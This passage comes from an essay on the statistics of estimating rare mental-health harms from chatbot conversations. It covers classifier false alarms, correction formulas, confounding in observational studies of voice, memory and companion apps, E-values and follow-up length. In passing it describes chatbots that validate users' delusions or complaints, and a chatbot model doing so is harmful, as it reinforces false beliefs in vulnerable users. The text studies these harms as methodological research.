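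If specificity falls to 99.8%, false alarms double to about 2,000 and total flags rise by 69%, to about 2,450, with no change in harm. A new model with a warmer tone could cause such a drop, and so could a small edit to the classifier's instructions.

A change in what people talk about could change a classifier's specificity. Specificity is an average over all harmless conversations, and some of them are much easier to mistake for harmful ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless role-play conversations and 0.01% of all other harmless conversations. If role-play makes up 9% of harmless conversations, specificity is 99.9%. If role-play grows to 19%, specificity drops to 99.8%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

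### What Anthropic's validation established

One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time.

The 96% agreement within one level is weak evidence of high specificity. A model could grade every moderate conversation as severe, greatly inflating the number of severe cases, and still be within one level on each of them. The study describes about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, of which about 1,140 were severe. If, for illustration, roughly 6,700 of the 7,200 were really moderate and Opus rated one in ten of those severe, about 670 of the 1,140 severe ratings (59%) would be wrong, but all 670 would count as agreement within one level.

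The sample was also very small for this purpose. Estimating a rate of 0.076% requires knowing the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Even if Opus had made no mistakes on 50 harmless conversations, that would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 6%. In fact, 13 of the 350 ratings were off by two levels or more.

The 50 conversations also did not resemble ordinary use. The team took them from English conversations that users had rated, and oversampled severe ones. This is a sensible way to test whether Opus recognises severe cases, but it leaves out most of the ordinary coding and homework conversations that could produce false alarms.

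The check on Haiku, the screening model, has a similar limitation. On 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Opus was the standard, so the check can't detect conversations that both models misread. Haiku also kept nearly 22% of the rated conversations, compared with 7.35% of ordinary ones, so the two groups clearly differ.

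For signs of actual distortion, the researchers adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many in the larger dataset, and this one didn't. The argument is partly right, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. If Opus flagged 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion, the whole process wrongly flagged at most 0.048%, so its specificity was at least 99.95%. But specificity would be about 99.95% even if all 720 flags were wrong, so we can't use it to work out how many were right.

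I doubt that they were all wrong, given how specific some of the summaries are about users ending relationships or losing money. But Opus clearly made some mistakes. When the team grouped the conversations flagged for treating Claude as an authority, the second most common type was users who instead insisted that Claude call *them* "Master".

Sharma and colleagues call their rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound, because the rates leave out people who never report back. That is true only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, and nobody has measured whether they do.

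### Correcting the count

If we know a classifier's error rates, we can work backwards from the share it flags to the true rate. Rearranging the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language models that grade text. In the illustration, it gives (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.05%, which is correct. But the answer depends enormously on the specificity we put in. Here is what the same 0.145% of flags implies, still assuming 90% sensitivity:

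| Assumed specificity | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | −0.06% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 0.16% |

The estimated rate comes out negative, which is impossible for a true rate, whenever the classifier flags fewer cases than its assumed false alarm rate would produce on its own. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to spot overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the estimate is zero whenever the flagged rate is under 3.2%. That may be reasonable for overlapping comments, but for harms that affect one conversation in 2,000, the estimate would nearly always be zero, even when the harms were occurring.

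The correction also fails if the classifier flags nothing, because no adjustment to a count of zero can recover the cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which a language model found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

How much checking would be enough? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the error rates from conversations that humans have also labelled, and include the uncertainty from that step:

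variance of π ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + π² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of conversations the model judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations that humans labelled. When harm is rare, the middle term dominates. In the illustration, if humans label 10,000 harmless conversations, the 95% interval around 0.05% is about ±0.07 percentage points, so it includes zero. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 percentage points would take about 475,000 labelled harmless conversations.

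Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide human labelling between harmless and harmful conversations. With the illustration's numbers, the best ratio is about 69 harmless conversations for every harmful one, whereas Anthropic's test set deliberately oversampled severe conversations.

In the illustration, skipping the language model and having humans label a random sample would give a narrower interval, about ±0.04 points, from the same 10,000 labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven models tested was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Human labelling of a random sample still isn't a good solution for rare harms, because reviewers would expect to find about five real cases in 10,000.

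### Comparing two groups with one classifier

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if harm is more common in one dataset than in another, provided that the classifier's error rates stay the same. That is a big assumption when comparing features. Suppose a company compares conversations with memory on and memory off. With memory on, Claude or ChatGPT may mention a user's sister by name and refer to last week's argument, which a classifier could mistake for an unhealthy attachment. If specificity is 99.9% without memory and 99.8% with it, and the true rate of harm is 0.05% in both groups, the flagged rate will be 1.69 times as high with memory on, even though memory has no effect on harm.

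*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both groups with the same error rates can make a comparison like this worse. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often. In one test, language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and one judge had a J of about 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate of the difference between them that had the wrong sign.

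Fiedler sensibly recommends checking whether J differs between the groups before relying on a shared correction, but when harms are rare, even a tiny difference in J matters. In the memory illustration, J is 0.899 without memory and 0.898 with it, and no ordinary validation study would detect that gap. The company would need to check the flags separately in each group.

### Having people read both piles

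A better remedy is for people to review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations. The true rate is then

π = (flagged share × share of flagged that are real) + (unflagged share × share of unflagged that are real)

Reviewing samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the illustration, suppose reviewers read 500 of the 1,450 flagged conversations and confirm 31%. The harmful conversations the classifier caught then make up between 0.039% and 0.051% of all conversations. Reviewers also read 9,500 unflagged conversations and, most likely, find nothing, which limits the missed cases to about 0.03% of all conversations. The true rate is therefore between about 0.04% and 0.08%. This range rules out zero and is much more informative than the corrected estimate, which uses the same 10,000 labels.

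Reviewers can improve their estimates by sampling more heavily from unflagged conversations that received high suspicion scores from the classifier, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops such a method for classifiers in live use.

Reviewers also miss harmful conversations, especially when these are very rare. In the illustration, only one unflagged conversation in 20,000 is harmful, so a reviewer could read for weeks without seeing one. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe how rarity makes labellers miss more real cases. They ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform in which the share of positives was fixed at 20% among the unlabelled cases, but was either 20% or 50% among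 the practice cases with known answers. They recommend adjusting the share among practice cases, asking labellers for probabilities instead of yes or no, and recalibrating the answers. A company could mix known harmful conversations into the ones its reviewers read, and shouldn't tell reviewers which conversations the classifier had flagged.

Some disagreement would remain even then. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model response was desirable.

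Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Anthropic's researchers read only conversations that users had given permission to view, which in practice meant rated ones. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the same kind of privacy tool, which shows researchers only categories and percentages. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Asking a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations would help, although people in crisis might be less likely to agree.

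### From conversations to people

Even a perfect count of conversations doesn't tell us how many people are affected. Take Anthropic's 0.048% and suppose, as an illustration, that everyone has 200 conversations a year. If harmful conversations strike at random, the share of people who have at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00048)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

But they probably don't strike at random. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on him is likely to bring it up again tomorrow. The average person has 200 × 0.00048 = 0.096 harmful conversations a year, so the share of people affected is 0.096 divided by the number that each affected person has:

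| Harmful conversations per affected person each year | Share of people affected |
|---|---|
| Spread at random (nearly always 1) | 9% |
| 5 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% |
| 200 (every conversation) | 0.048% |

The same published rate is therefore consistent with anywhere from one person in 11 to one in 2,000 being affected. If bad conversations happen occasionally across the whole population, the model needs to be improved, but if a small group has them constantly, those people may need individual help.

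A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07% would mean 0.07% of users in a year if the same people were affected every week, or about 3.6% if different people were affected each week.

OpenAI's two columns give some indication of how concentrated flagged messages are among users. For psychosis or mania, the share of users flagged is seven times the share of messages flagged. If the average user sends 20 messages a week (an invented number), a flagged user has about 20/7, or three, flagged messages that week. These messages are somewhat clustered within the week, but the data don't show whether the same person is flagged again the next week.

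The way messages are sampled can also affect the count. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* compares two OpenAI series that used the same instructions to classify what people ask ChatGPT. By mid-2025, seeking information made up 24% of use in the first series and 18.3% in the second. The first took one message from each sampled conversation, which gives short and long conversations the same weight. The second sampled a million messages a month. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from this difference, but a harm that happens mostly in very long conversations would look rarer with the first method. Error rates also have to use the same unit as the count. *Catching One in Five* warns that its corrected rates are only rough because it measured sensitivity per pattern of defects and applied it to a rate per turn.

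The number of people affected can also grow while the rate per conversation stays the same. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often over time, which gives each of them more chances to have a harmful conversation.

Counting the users who have ever been flagged would not easily fix these problems, because false alarms accumulate. With 99.9% specificity, a person who has 200 harmless conversations a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and a person who has 1,000 has a 63% chance. Heavy users would appear to be at much greater risk even if nobody came to any harm. Requiring several flags in different weeks would reduce the problem, unless the classifier kept making the same mistake about the same person, such as a novelist writing about a cult.

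### What a single transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues had only single transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the 720 conversations with apparent reality distortion came from 720 people or from 50.

The counts also did not capture harm that builds up across conversations. Suppose Claude agrees a little too readily with a woman's complaints about her husband every night for three months. Each conversation might be rated mild, so none would be counted as severe, although together they could do more damage than one severe conversation.

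Consequences often come up later, in a new conversation. A man who sends an angry message to his brother on Monday may not mention regretting it until Thursday, and the classifier could recognise regret only if it appeared in the same transcript as the advice. This is probably one reason why the team found no cases of actual value judgement distortion in 1.5 million conversations, and they say this shouldn't count as evidence that there were none. Regret is also an unreliable sign because most of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

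Reading transcripts separately loses even more information when the model has persistent memory. A user may voice a suspicion in March that the model repeats as fact in June. The June transcript shows the claim without its history, and a reader may find nothing wrong in the March one. Neither transcript can show what the user was like before memory was switched on.

Companies could fix some of this without anyone reading more private conversations. OpenAI already links messages to users to produce its weekly figures, and it has linked them over longer periods to compare people who talk to ChatGPT with people who type. A company could have its privacy tool count flags for each user over six months and publish only how many users had one flag, how many had two to five, and how many had more. To learn what happened to those users afterwards, somebody would have to ask them. Anthropic has suggested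 follow-up interviews with people who seek personal guidance.

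## Comparing heavy and light users

A company that knows exactly how many of its users had harmful conversations still doesn't know how many of them would have come to harm anyway. The easiest way to estimate this is to compare people who use a feature heavily with people who use it lightly or not at all, which requires only existing telemetry and no change to the product. But someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot for three hours a night probably differed from other users before the first conversation.

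### Voice and text on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, made a large comparison of this kind. It began with 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, some typed and some using one of ChatGPT's two voice modes. A language model searched them for emotional signs, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling a user "honey". The model detected most of these signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

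Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice, so more emotional conversations among voice users would not by themselves show that voice causes them. In their randomised trial, voice users showed no clear excess of emotional signs. In the usage data, the older Standard Voice Mode, which turned speech into text, sent it to a text model and read out the answer, set off the classifiers slightly more often than the newer Advanced Voice Mode, which processed the sound directly. If lifelike speech were the main cause, the newer mode should have set them off more often, although Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not have got used to it yet.

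Conversation length may also explain part of the gap. The standard procedure checked each message separately and flagged the whole conversation if any message showed the sign. False alarms therefore accumulate over a long conversation, just as they do over a year of conversations. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages, a harmless conversation would have a 4.9% chance of being flagged with 10 messages and a 26% chance with 60. Spoken conversations could easily contain more messages than typed ones, because people tend to ask a voice model one thing at a time but type several questions at once.

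Phang and colleagues describe a correction for this. If a conversation has N messages, of which m have flags, its score becomes the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flag:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, one flagged message among 60 scores 1/6 instead of 1. When the team applied the correction to data from the trial, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to everyone else's. The published voice and text figures do not include the correction.

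### The heaviest voice users

The team then followed two groups over time. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice messages on any day joined the "power users" and stayed in that group until the study ended. The controls were a random sample of Advanced Voice users. Since everyone in both groups used voice, this comparison can't show whether voice is worse than text.

Power users set off every classifier more often than controls did, and the pet-name classifier more than twice as often. The model judged each of these conversations as a whole, but a long transcript still has more places to find a sign. The signs were also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of a few people's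 conversations.

The two groups looked much more alike when the team asked users about themselves. A short pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from controls and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in each group called it a friend. The survey missed people who used only the app because it appeared only on the website, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

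The records of power users also leave out the weeks in which their use became heavy, because people entered the group only after a day of extreme use. After that day, the emotional signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, though they became more common in a small group. We should expect some decline, because people chosen for an unusually intense day tend to have calmer days later. Phang and colleagues say they lack the information to tell whether the increases came from the model or from events in people's lives.

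### Twice the risk with no effect

When people sort themselves into the groups under comparison, the result is usually confounding, a difference that comes from who is in each group and not from the exposure. The size of the problem is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of a company's users are vulnerable, perhaps because of an earlier psychotic episode. Of these, 40% become heavy users of the voice channel, compared with 10% of everyone else. A vulnerable person has a 1% chance of a serious crisis each year, other people have a 0.1% chance, and voice makes no difference to either. Among 100,000 users we would expect this:

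| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Other people | 9,500 | 85,500 |
| Expected crises in a year | 29.5 | 115.5 |
| Yearly risk | 0.26% | 0.13% |

Heavy users have 1.97 times the risk of the rest. An analyst who treated this ratio as causal would attribute about half of heavy users' crises to voice, which caused none of them. More data wouldn't correct the mistake, because the ratio would still be 1.97 with 100 million users. The very narrow confidence interval would make the mistake look more convincing.

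Confounding can also hide a real harm. Memory is on for most people, so the comparison group is the people who have switched it off, which might include many who fear that someone is watching them. Suppose that 40% of vulnerable users switch memory off, compared with 10% of others, and that memory raises everybody's risk of a crisis by half. The risk is then 0.20% with memory on and 0.26% with it off. Memory appears to cut the risk by about a quarter, even though it causes a third of the crises among the people who have it on.

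### Which came first?

Self-selection can reflect differences between users that existed long before they started using the app. Reverse causation is a more specific problem, in which the outcome, or its early stages, causes the use. For example, someone becoming manic sleeps very little and may talk to a chatbot at four in the morning mainly because nobody else is awake.

A survey taken at a single time can't show whether heavy AI use causes harm or people who are already struggling use AI more. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. Those who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. When the researchers separated use by purpose, only personal use, not use for work or school, was associated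 with more symptoms. They write that the results fit equally well with AI causing depressive symptoms and with depressive symptoms leading people to use more AI.

Some distressed people do seek out chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another US survey, reports that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. Since the question was specifically about support, it seems more likely that the distress came first.

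Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence about the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). They also tracked events such as breakups and relocations to keep these from distorting the results (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026).

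Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The single question might pick up short-lived changes that the broader measure misses, or it might be noisier.

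### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, romantic partners and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction and loneliness.

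People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later. The standardized coefficient was 0.42, so a person one standard deviation above average in the first survey was, other things equal, 0.42 standard deviations above average in the second. More intensive use at the second survey went with slightly lower well-being at that survey, with a coefficient of −0.08 (95% interval −0.14 to −0.01). By comparison, earlier well-being predicted later well-being with a coefficient of 0.75.

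Zhang and colleagues report an indirect association of about −0.03 (0.42 × −0.08) between early use and later well-being, running through continued use. Early use had no significant association with later well-being beyond this. A harm that works through continued use would produce the same result, so this isn't good evidence of safety. But the case for harm then rests entirely on use and well-being that people reported in the same survey, and people who feel bad that month may use the app more.

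The second part of Zhang and colleagues' argument has the same weakness. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). They interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But all three measurements came from the second survey, and the results would be similar if people who had lost touch with their friends felt worse and used Character.AI more.

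The researchers tested the timing problem by replacing use at the second survey with simulated values for some point during the year. The association stayed negative, but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to use at the first survey. A harmful effect that wears off quickly would produce that pattern, and so would a bad month that both raises use and lowers well-being.

Another difficulty is that 63% of participants dropped out. Most of them had left Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each standard deviation of heavier use at baseline, and by about 27% for each standard deviation of higher well-being. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, but the first figure includes everyone and the second only those who returned, so the drop doesn't mean that users became that much less happy.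 Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for dropout, but the correction can't fully account for reasons for leaving that they didn't measure.

### Adjusting for how people were before

The most common remedy for confounding is to compare people who were alike at the start. In the voice illustration, this removes the confounding completely if the company knows who is vulnerable. Vulnerable people have a 1% risk whether or not they become heavy users, and other people have a 0.1% risk either way, so the risk ratio within each group is 1.

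In practice the company would have to identify vulnerable people with something like a screening questionnaire. Suppose it identifies 60% of them and wrongly labels 5% of other people as vulnerable. Adjusting for its result lowers the risk ratio from 1.97 to about 1.7, which leaves most of the bias in place even though the analyst can truthfully report having adjusted for vulnerability.

Adjustment therefore assumes that the researchers have accurately measured everything that affects both use and the outcome. Telemetry is poorly suited to this. In early 2025, Phang and colleagues noted that ChatGPT did not collect even users' gender or their earlier familiarity with AI. Surveys can cover much more, but only up to the day people answer them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the first survey. If a participant's mother died six months later, he might begin spending his nights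 on Character.AI and feel terrible at the second survey. Adjusting for his earlier well-being would not account for her death, so the app would still appear responsible for his distress.

### Imitating a trial

Researchers can also describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run and look for records that resemble it. They specify who could have joined, when follow-up starts, what each group does from then on, and how they will count outcomes. To study the effect of a memory feature, they might take everyone who has had an account for six months with memory off. When one of these people switches it on, follow-up starts that day for both that person and a similar person who leaves it off.

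Fixing the starting day prevents some serious errors. If the researchers defined heavy users as people who used the voice channel heavily all year, anyone who had a breakdown in February and stopped would count as a light user. That definition would make the heavy group look safer than it was. But imitating a trial doesn't randomly assign people to groups, so the researchers still have to assume that, after matching, people who switched memory on were at no greater risk of harm beforehand than people who didn't.

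*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who didn't post about AI at all. For each Replika user, the researchers collected a year of posts before and after that person's first appearance in a Replika forum. The people who didn't post about AI had no natural starting day, so the researchers gave them invented ones, spread over the calendar in the same way as the real ones.

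They then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with that person's posting history, vocabulary and earlier distress would be a Replika user. They sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared outcomes within each band. After the exclusions, 1,984 Replika users remained. The table gives the estimated difference in the language of posts between Replika users and each comparison group.

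| Language about | Compared with users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

The estimates for loneliness and suicidal thoughts are in the same direction in every column. For anxiety, Replika appears to help or makes no clear difference, depending on the comparison.

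Yuan and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If lonely language rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 3% to 4% among the others (invented figures), the estimate would be 2 percentage points. The method removes any constant difference between the groups, even an unmeasured one. With it, lonely and suicidal language rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups, but the 20% reduction in anxiety relative to voice assistant users became a small, non-significant increase.

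The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. A breakup that leads someone to download Replika violates that assumption, because the person would have become lonelier anyway. The starting day was also the day of the first post in a Replika forum, which may have come long after the first conversation. The researchers identified Replika users partly by phrases that some of them wrote only after that day, so later attachment affected who was in the group. People who join a forum about AI companions may also write more about loneliness because its members talk about it.

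### When vulnerability changes along the way

A lonely person may use an AI heavily in February, become lonelier in March as a result, and so use it even more in April. Ordinary adjustment can't isolate the effect of use in this case, because adjusting for loneliness in March removes part of the harm caused by February's use from the estimate, while not adjusting for it leaves April's use confounded.

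One solution is to weight people instead of holding their loneliness fixed. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of having the level of use they had. In the voice illustration, a vulnerable person had a 40% chance of being a heavy user, so each vulnerable heavy user counts as 2.5 people. Each heavy user who isn't vulnerable counts as 10. The heavy group then represents 5,000 vulnerable people and 95,000 others, the same mix as the whole user base. Weighting the light group in the same way gives it that mix too. Both groups then have a risk of 0.145%, and the false effect disappears.

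With monthly data, the researchers use each person's history to estimate the probability of their level of use each month, then multiply these probabilities together. Epidemiologists call the result a marginal structural model. It needs good monthly measurements of whatever drives use. A survey sent out on the 1st will miss a crisis that begins on the 3rd and raises the person's use by the 5th. The model also needs some people in every situation to use the chatbot lightly. If only 1% of people in an acute crisis do so, each of them has to represent 100 people, and a few unusual individuals can determine the result.

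### Outcomes the chatbot can't have caused

Researchers can check for leftover confounding with a negative-control outcome, which is one the chatbot could not have affected. A good candidate is an event from before the exposure existed. For example, with consent and linked health records, a company could count psychiatric admissions in the year before its voice channel launched. If people who later became heavy voice users already had twice the admissions of other users, voice use could not have caused that difference.

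In the illustration, if vulnerability affected admissions as it affected later crises, the earlier ratio would also be 1.97, and an analyst should suspect that selection explained all of the later one. Suppose instead that the ratio was 2 before the launch and 3 after it. Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one suggests that voice multiplied the risk by 1.5. This assumes that confounding was equally strong in both periods, which may be false. If many people took up voice because they had just left hospital, the earlier ratio would exaggerate how ill they were likely to be a year later, and dividing by it could hide a real harm.

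A poorly chosen control can also give false reassurance. Heavy and light users might break their wrists equally often but still differ in their risk of psychosis.

### Comparing people with themselves

A person's childhood, diagnosis and temperament hardly change from one month to the next, so comparing a bad week with an ordinary week in the same person's life controls for them, even if no one has measured them.

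Suppose researchers study 100 people who had a crisis, and compare each person's use in the week before it with their use in a week two months earlier. Ten people used voice heavily in both weeks and 30 in neither, so these 40 provide no information about timing. Fifty used it heavily only in the week before the crisis, and ten only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is 50/10, or 5, which looks like strong evidence that heavy use brings on a crisis.

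But the design assumes that nothing else relevant changed between the two weeks, which is unlikely for a person approaching a crisis. Insomnia, agitation and quarrels with friends could all increase voice use in the final week, so these 100 people could produce an odds ratio of 5 even if the chatbot were harmless. General growth in voice use would also bias the comparison, though less, because even people who were well would tend to use it more in the later week.

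Researchers can leave out the last few weeks of usage data before the harm and check whether use rose before the first symptoms. This works reasonably well for a sudden event, such as sending a large sum to a fraudster, but a psychotic illness can develop over many months. If the AI's memory does harm by reinforcing a belief over those months, leaving them out removes the evidence of harm along with the reverse causation.

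### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Since no method removes all confounding, it's useful to know how much of it would be needed to explain a result. The E-value answers this. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome in order to account for the whole association:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the voice illustration, this is 1.97 + √(1.97 × 0.97), or about 3.3. A hidden factor could explain the doubling of risk if it was 3.3 times as common among heavy users and also multiplied the risk of a crisis by 3.3. Vulnerability is about five times as common among heavy users (17.4% against 3.4%) and raises the risk tenfold, so both ratios exceed 3.3.

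Once chance variation is taken into account, a weaker hidden factor could explain the difference between heavy and light users. With 100,000 users, the 95% interval for the risk ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.9, and a hidden factor with ratios of just under 2 would be enough to bring the lower end down to 1.

The depression result in Perlis and colleagues is also fragile by the same calculation. Their odds ratio of 1.29 has an E-value of roughly 1.5, using a standard approximation for common outcomes. They say they couldn't rule out an earlier psychiatric diagnosis as a confounder. Such a diagnosis might well be 1.5 times as common among daily users, and it would surely raise the risk of current depression by more than a factor of 1.5.

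The E-value has no threshold above which a finding is safe. An E-value of 3.3 would be reassuring if the only plausible hidden factors were weak, but a history of psychosis very strongly predicts another episode. The formula also accounts only for confounding, not for bias from a classifier that flags long conversations or a survey that loses its heaviest users.

### Symptom or dose?

Heavy use might cause harm, or it might be a symptom of distress. A steady rise in risk with hours of use doesn't show which, because the same pattern would appear if the chatbot were harmless and people used it more as they became more ill.

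The evidence for the symptom reading is fairly good. Distressed people seek chatbots out, and people who want emotional conversations seem to choose voice. Users also bring existing expectations to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a plain study chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the study chatbot, and the two began to converge from the third week.

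An experiment gives some support to the dose reading. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. If AI use were purely a symptom of loneliness, giving it up shouldn't have made people less lonely.

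However, people who reported more hours of daily use did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had held an account for longer did. Errors in the self-reported hours may have obscured a real relationship. The study also probably excluded the people most attached to AI, because everyone in it had agreed to give it up for $40 a week.

Hours may also be a bad measure of dose, because an hour of translation is not the same exposure as an hour of being told that one's neighbours are spies. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used AI and depressive symptoms. Using AI to search for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and using it for companionship and writing help with slightly more. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that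 older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. But among those users, the ones more dependent on it were lonelier, even after adjustment for how often they used it.

Heavy chatbot use can be both a symptom of a person's illness and a cause of its worsening. Early mania may keep a man up all night talking to a chatbot, which then agrees with his theories and gives him a reason to stay up the next night. The Vanderbilt raters judged most of their cases to be roughly of this kind.

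What a company should do depends on which reading is right. Persuading all 11,500 heavy users in the illustration to cut back could prevent 14 or 15 crises a year if heavy voice use itself doubled the risk, but none if it is only a symptom. Heavy use wouldn't be much of a warning sign either, since about 80% of the crises would happen to people who weren't heavy users.

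## Harms that appear months after exposure

A company that removed all confounding could still get the wrong answer by looking too early. The Human Line Project accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed describe a median of 12 months of chatbot use (interquartile range 5 to 24 months). The main randomised trials of chatbots lasted four weeks, so they couldn't have detected a harm that takes six months to develop, however many people took part.

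The 12-month figure measures total length of use, not how long the harm takes to develop. Only 64 of the 185 accounts gave a length of use, and that length includes any months of harmless use before the trouble began and any months of use afterward. The relevant exposure may also have started later than the use did. ChatGPT began drawing on past chats automatically in April 2025, so a person who had used it for a year and became ill that June had been exposed to automatic memory for only about two months.

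The medians for length of use and length of symptoms mostly describe different people, because users themselves gave 59 of the 64 figures for length of use, while families and friends gave 67 of the 84 figures for length of symptoms. Subtracting the median length of symptoms, 4 months, from the median length of use therefore doesn't show that harm takes about eight months to begin. The data end in early February 2026, about ten months after automatic memory began, so they also can't include any harm from it that took longer than that to appear.

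### Looking too early or too late

Suppose that memory has no effect for three months and then doubles the monthly risk of a crisis. A four-week trial would find no effect. A six-month study would find a risk ratio of about 1.5 and a one-year study about 1.75, because both averages include the first three months, when memory had no effect.

The right length of follow-up also depends on how long an effect lasts after the exposure stops. In *Point*, an article on when epidemiologists should start following people, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015) compare two risks of the contraceptive pill. Its effect on blood clots ends soon after a woman stops taking it, so follow-up can end about three months later, but a study of breast cancer has to continue for many years. Similarly, a chatbot's false claim that an offer ends tonight may stop mattering when the chat ends, but a delusion could continue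 after the user closes their account. If analysts count people as exposed only while the chatbot's memory is on, they will assign a breakdown two weeks after someone switches it off to the group without memory.

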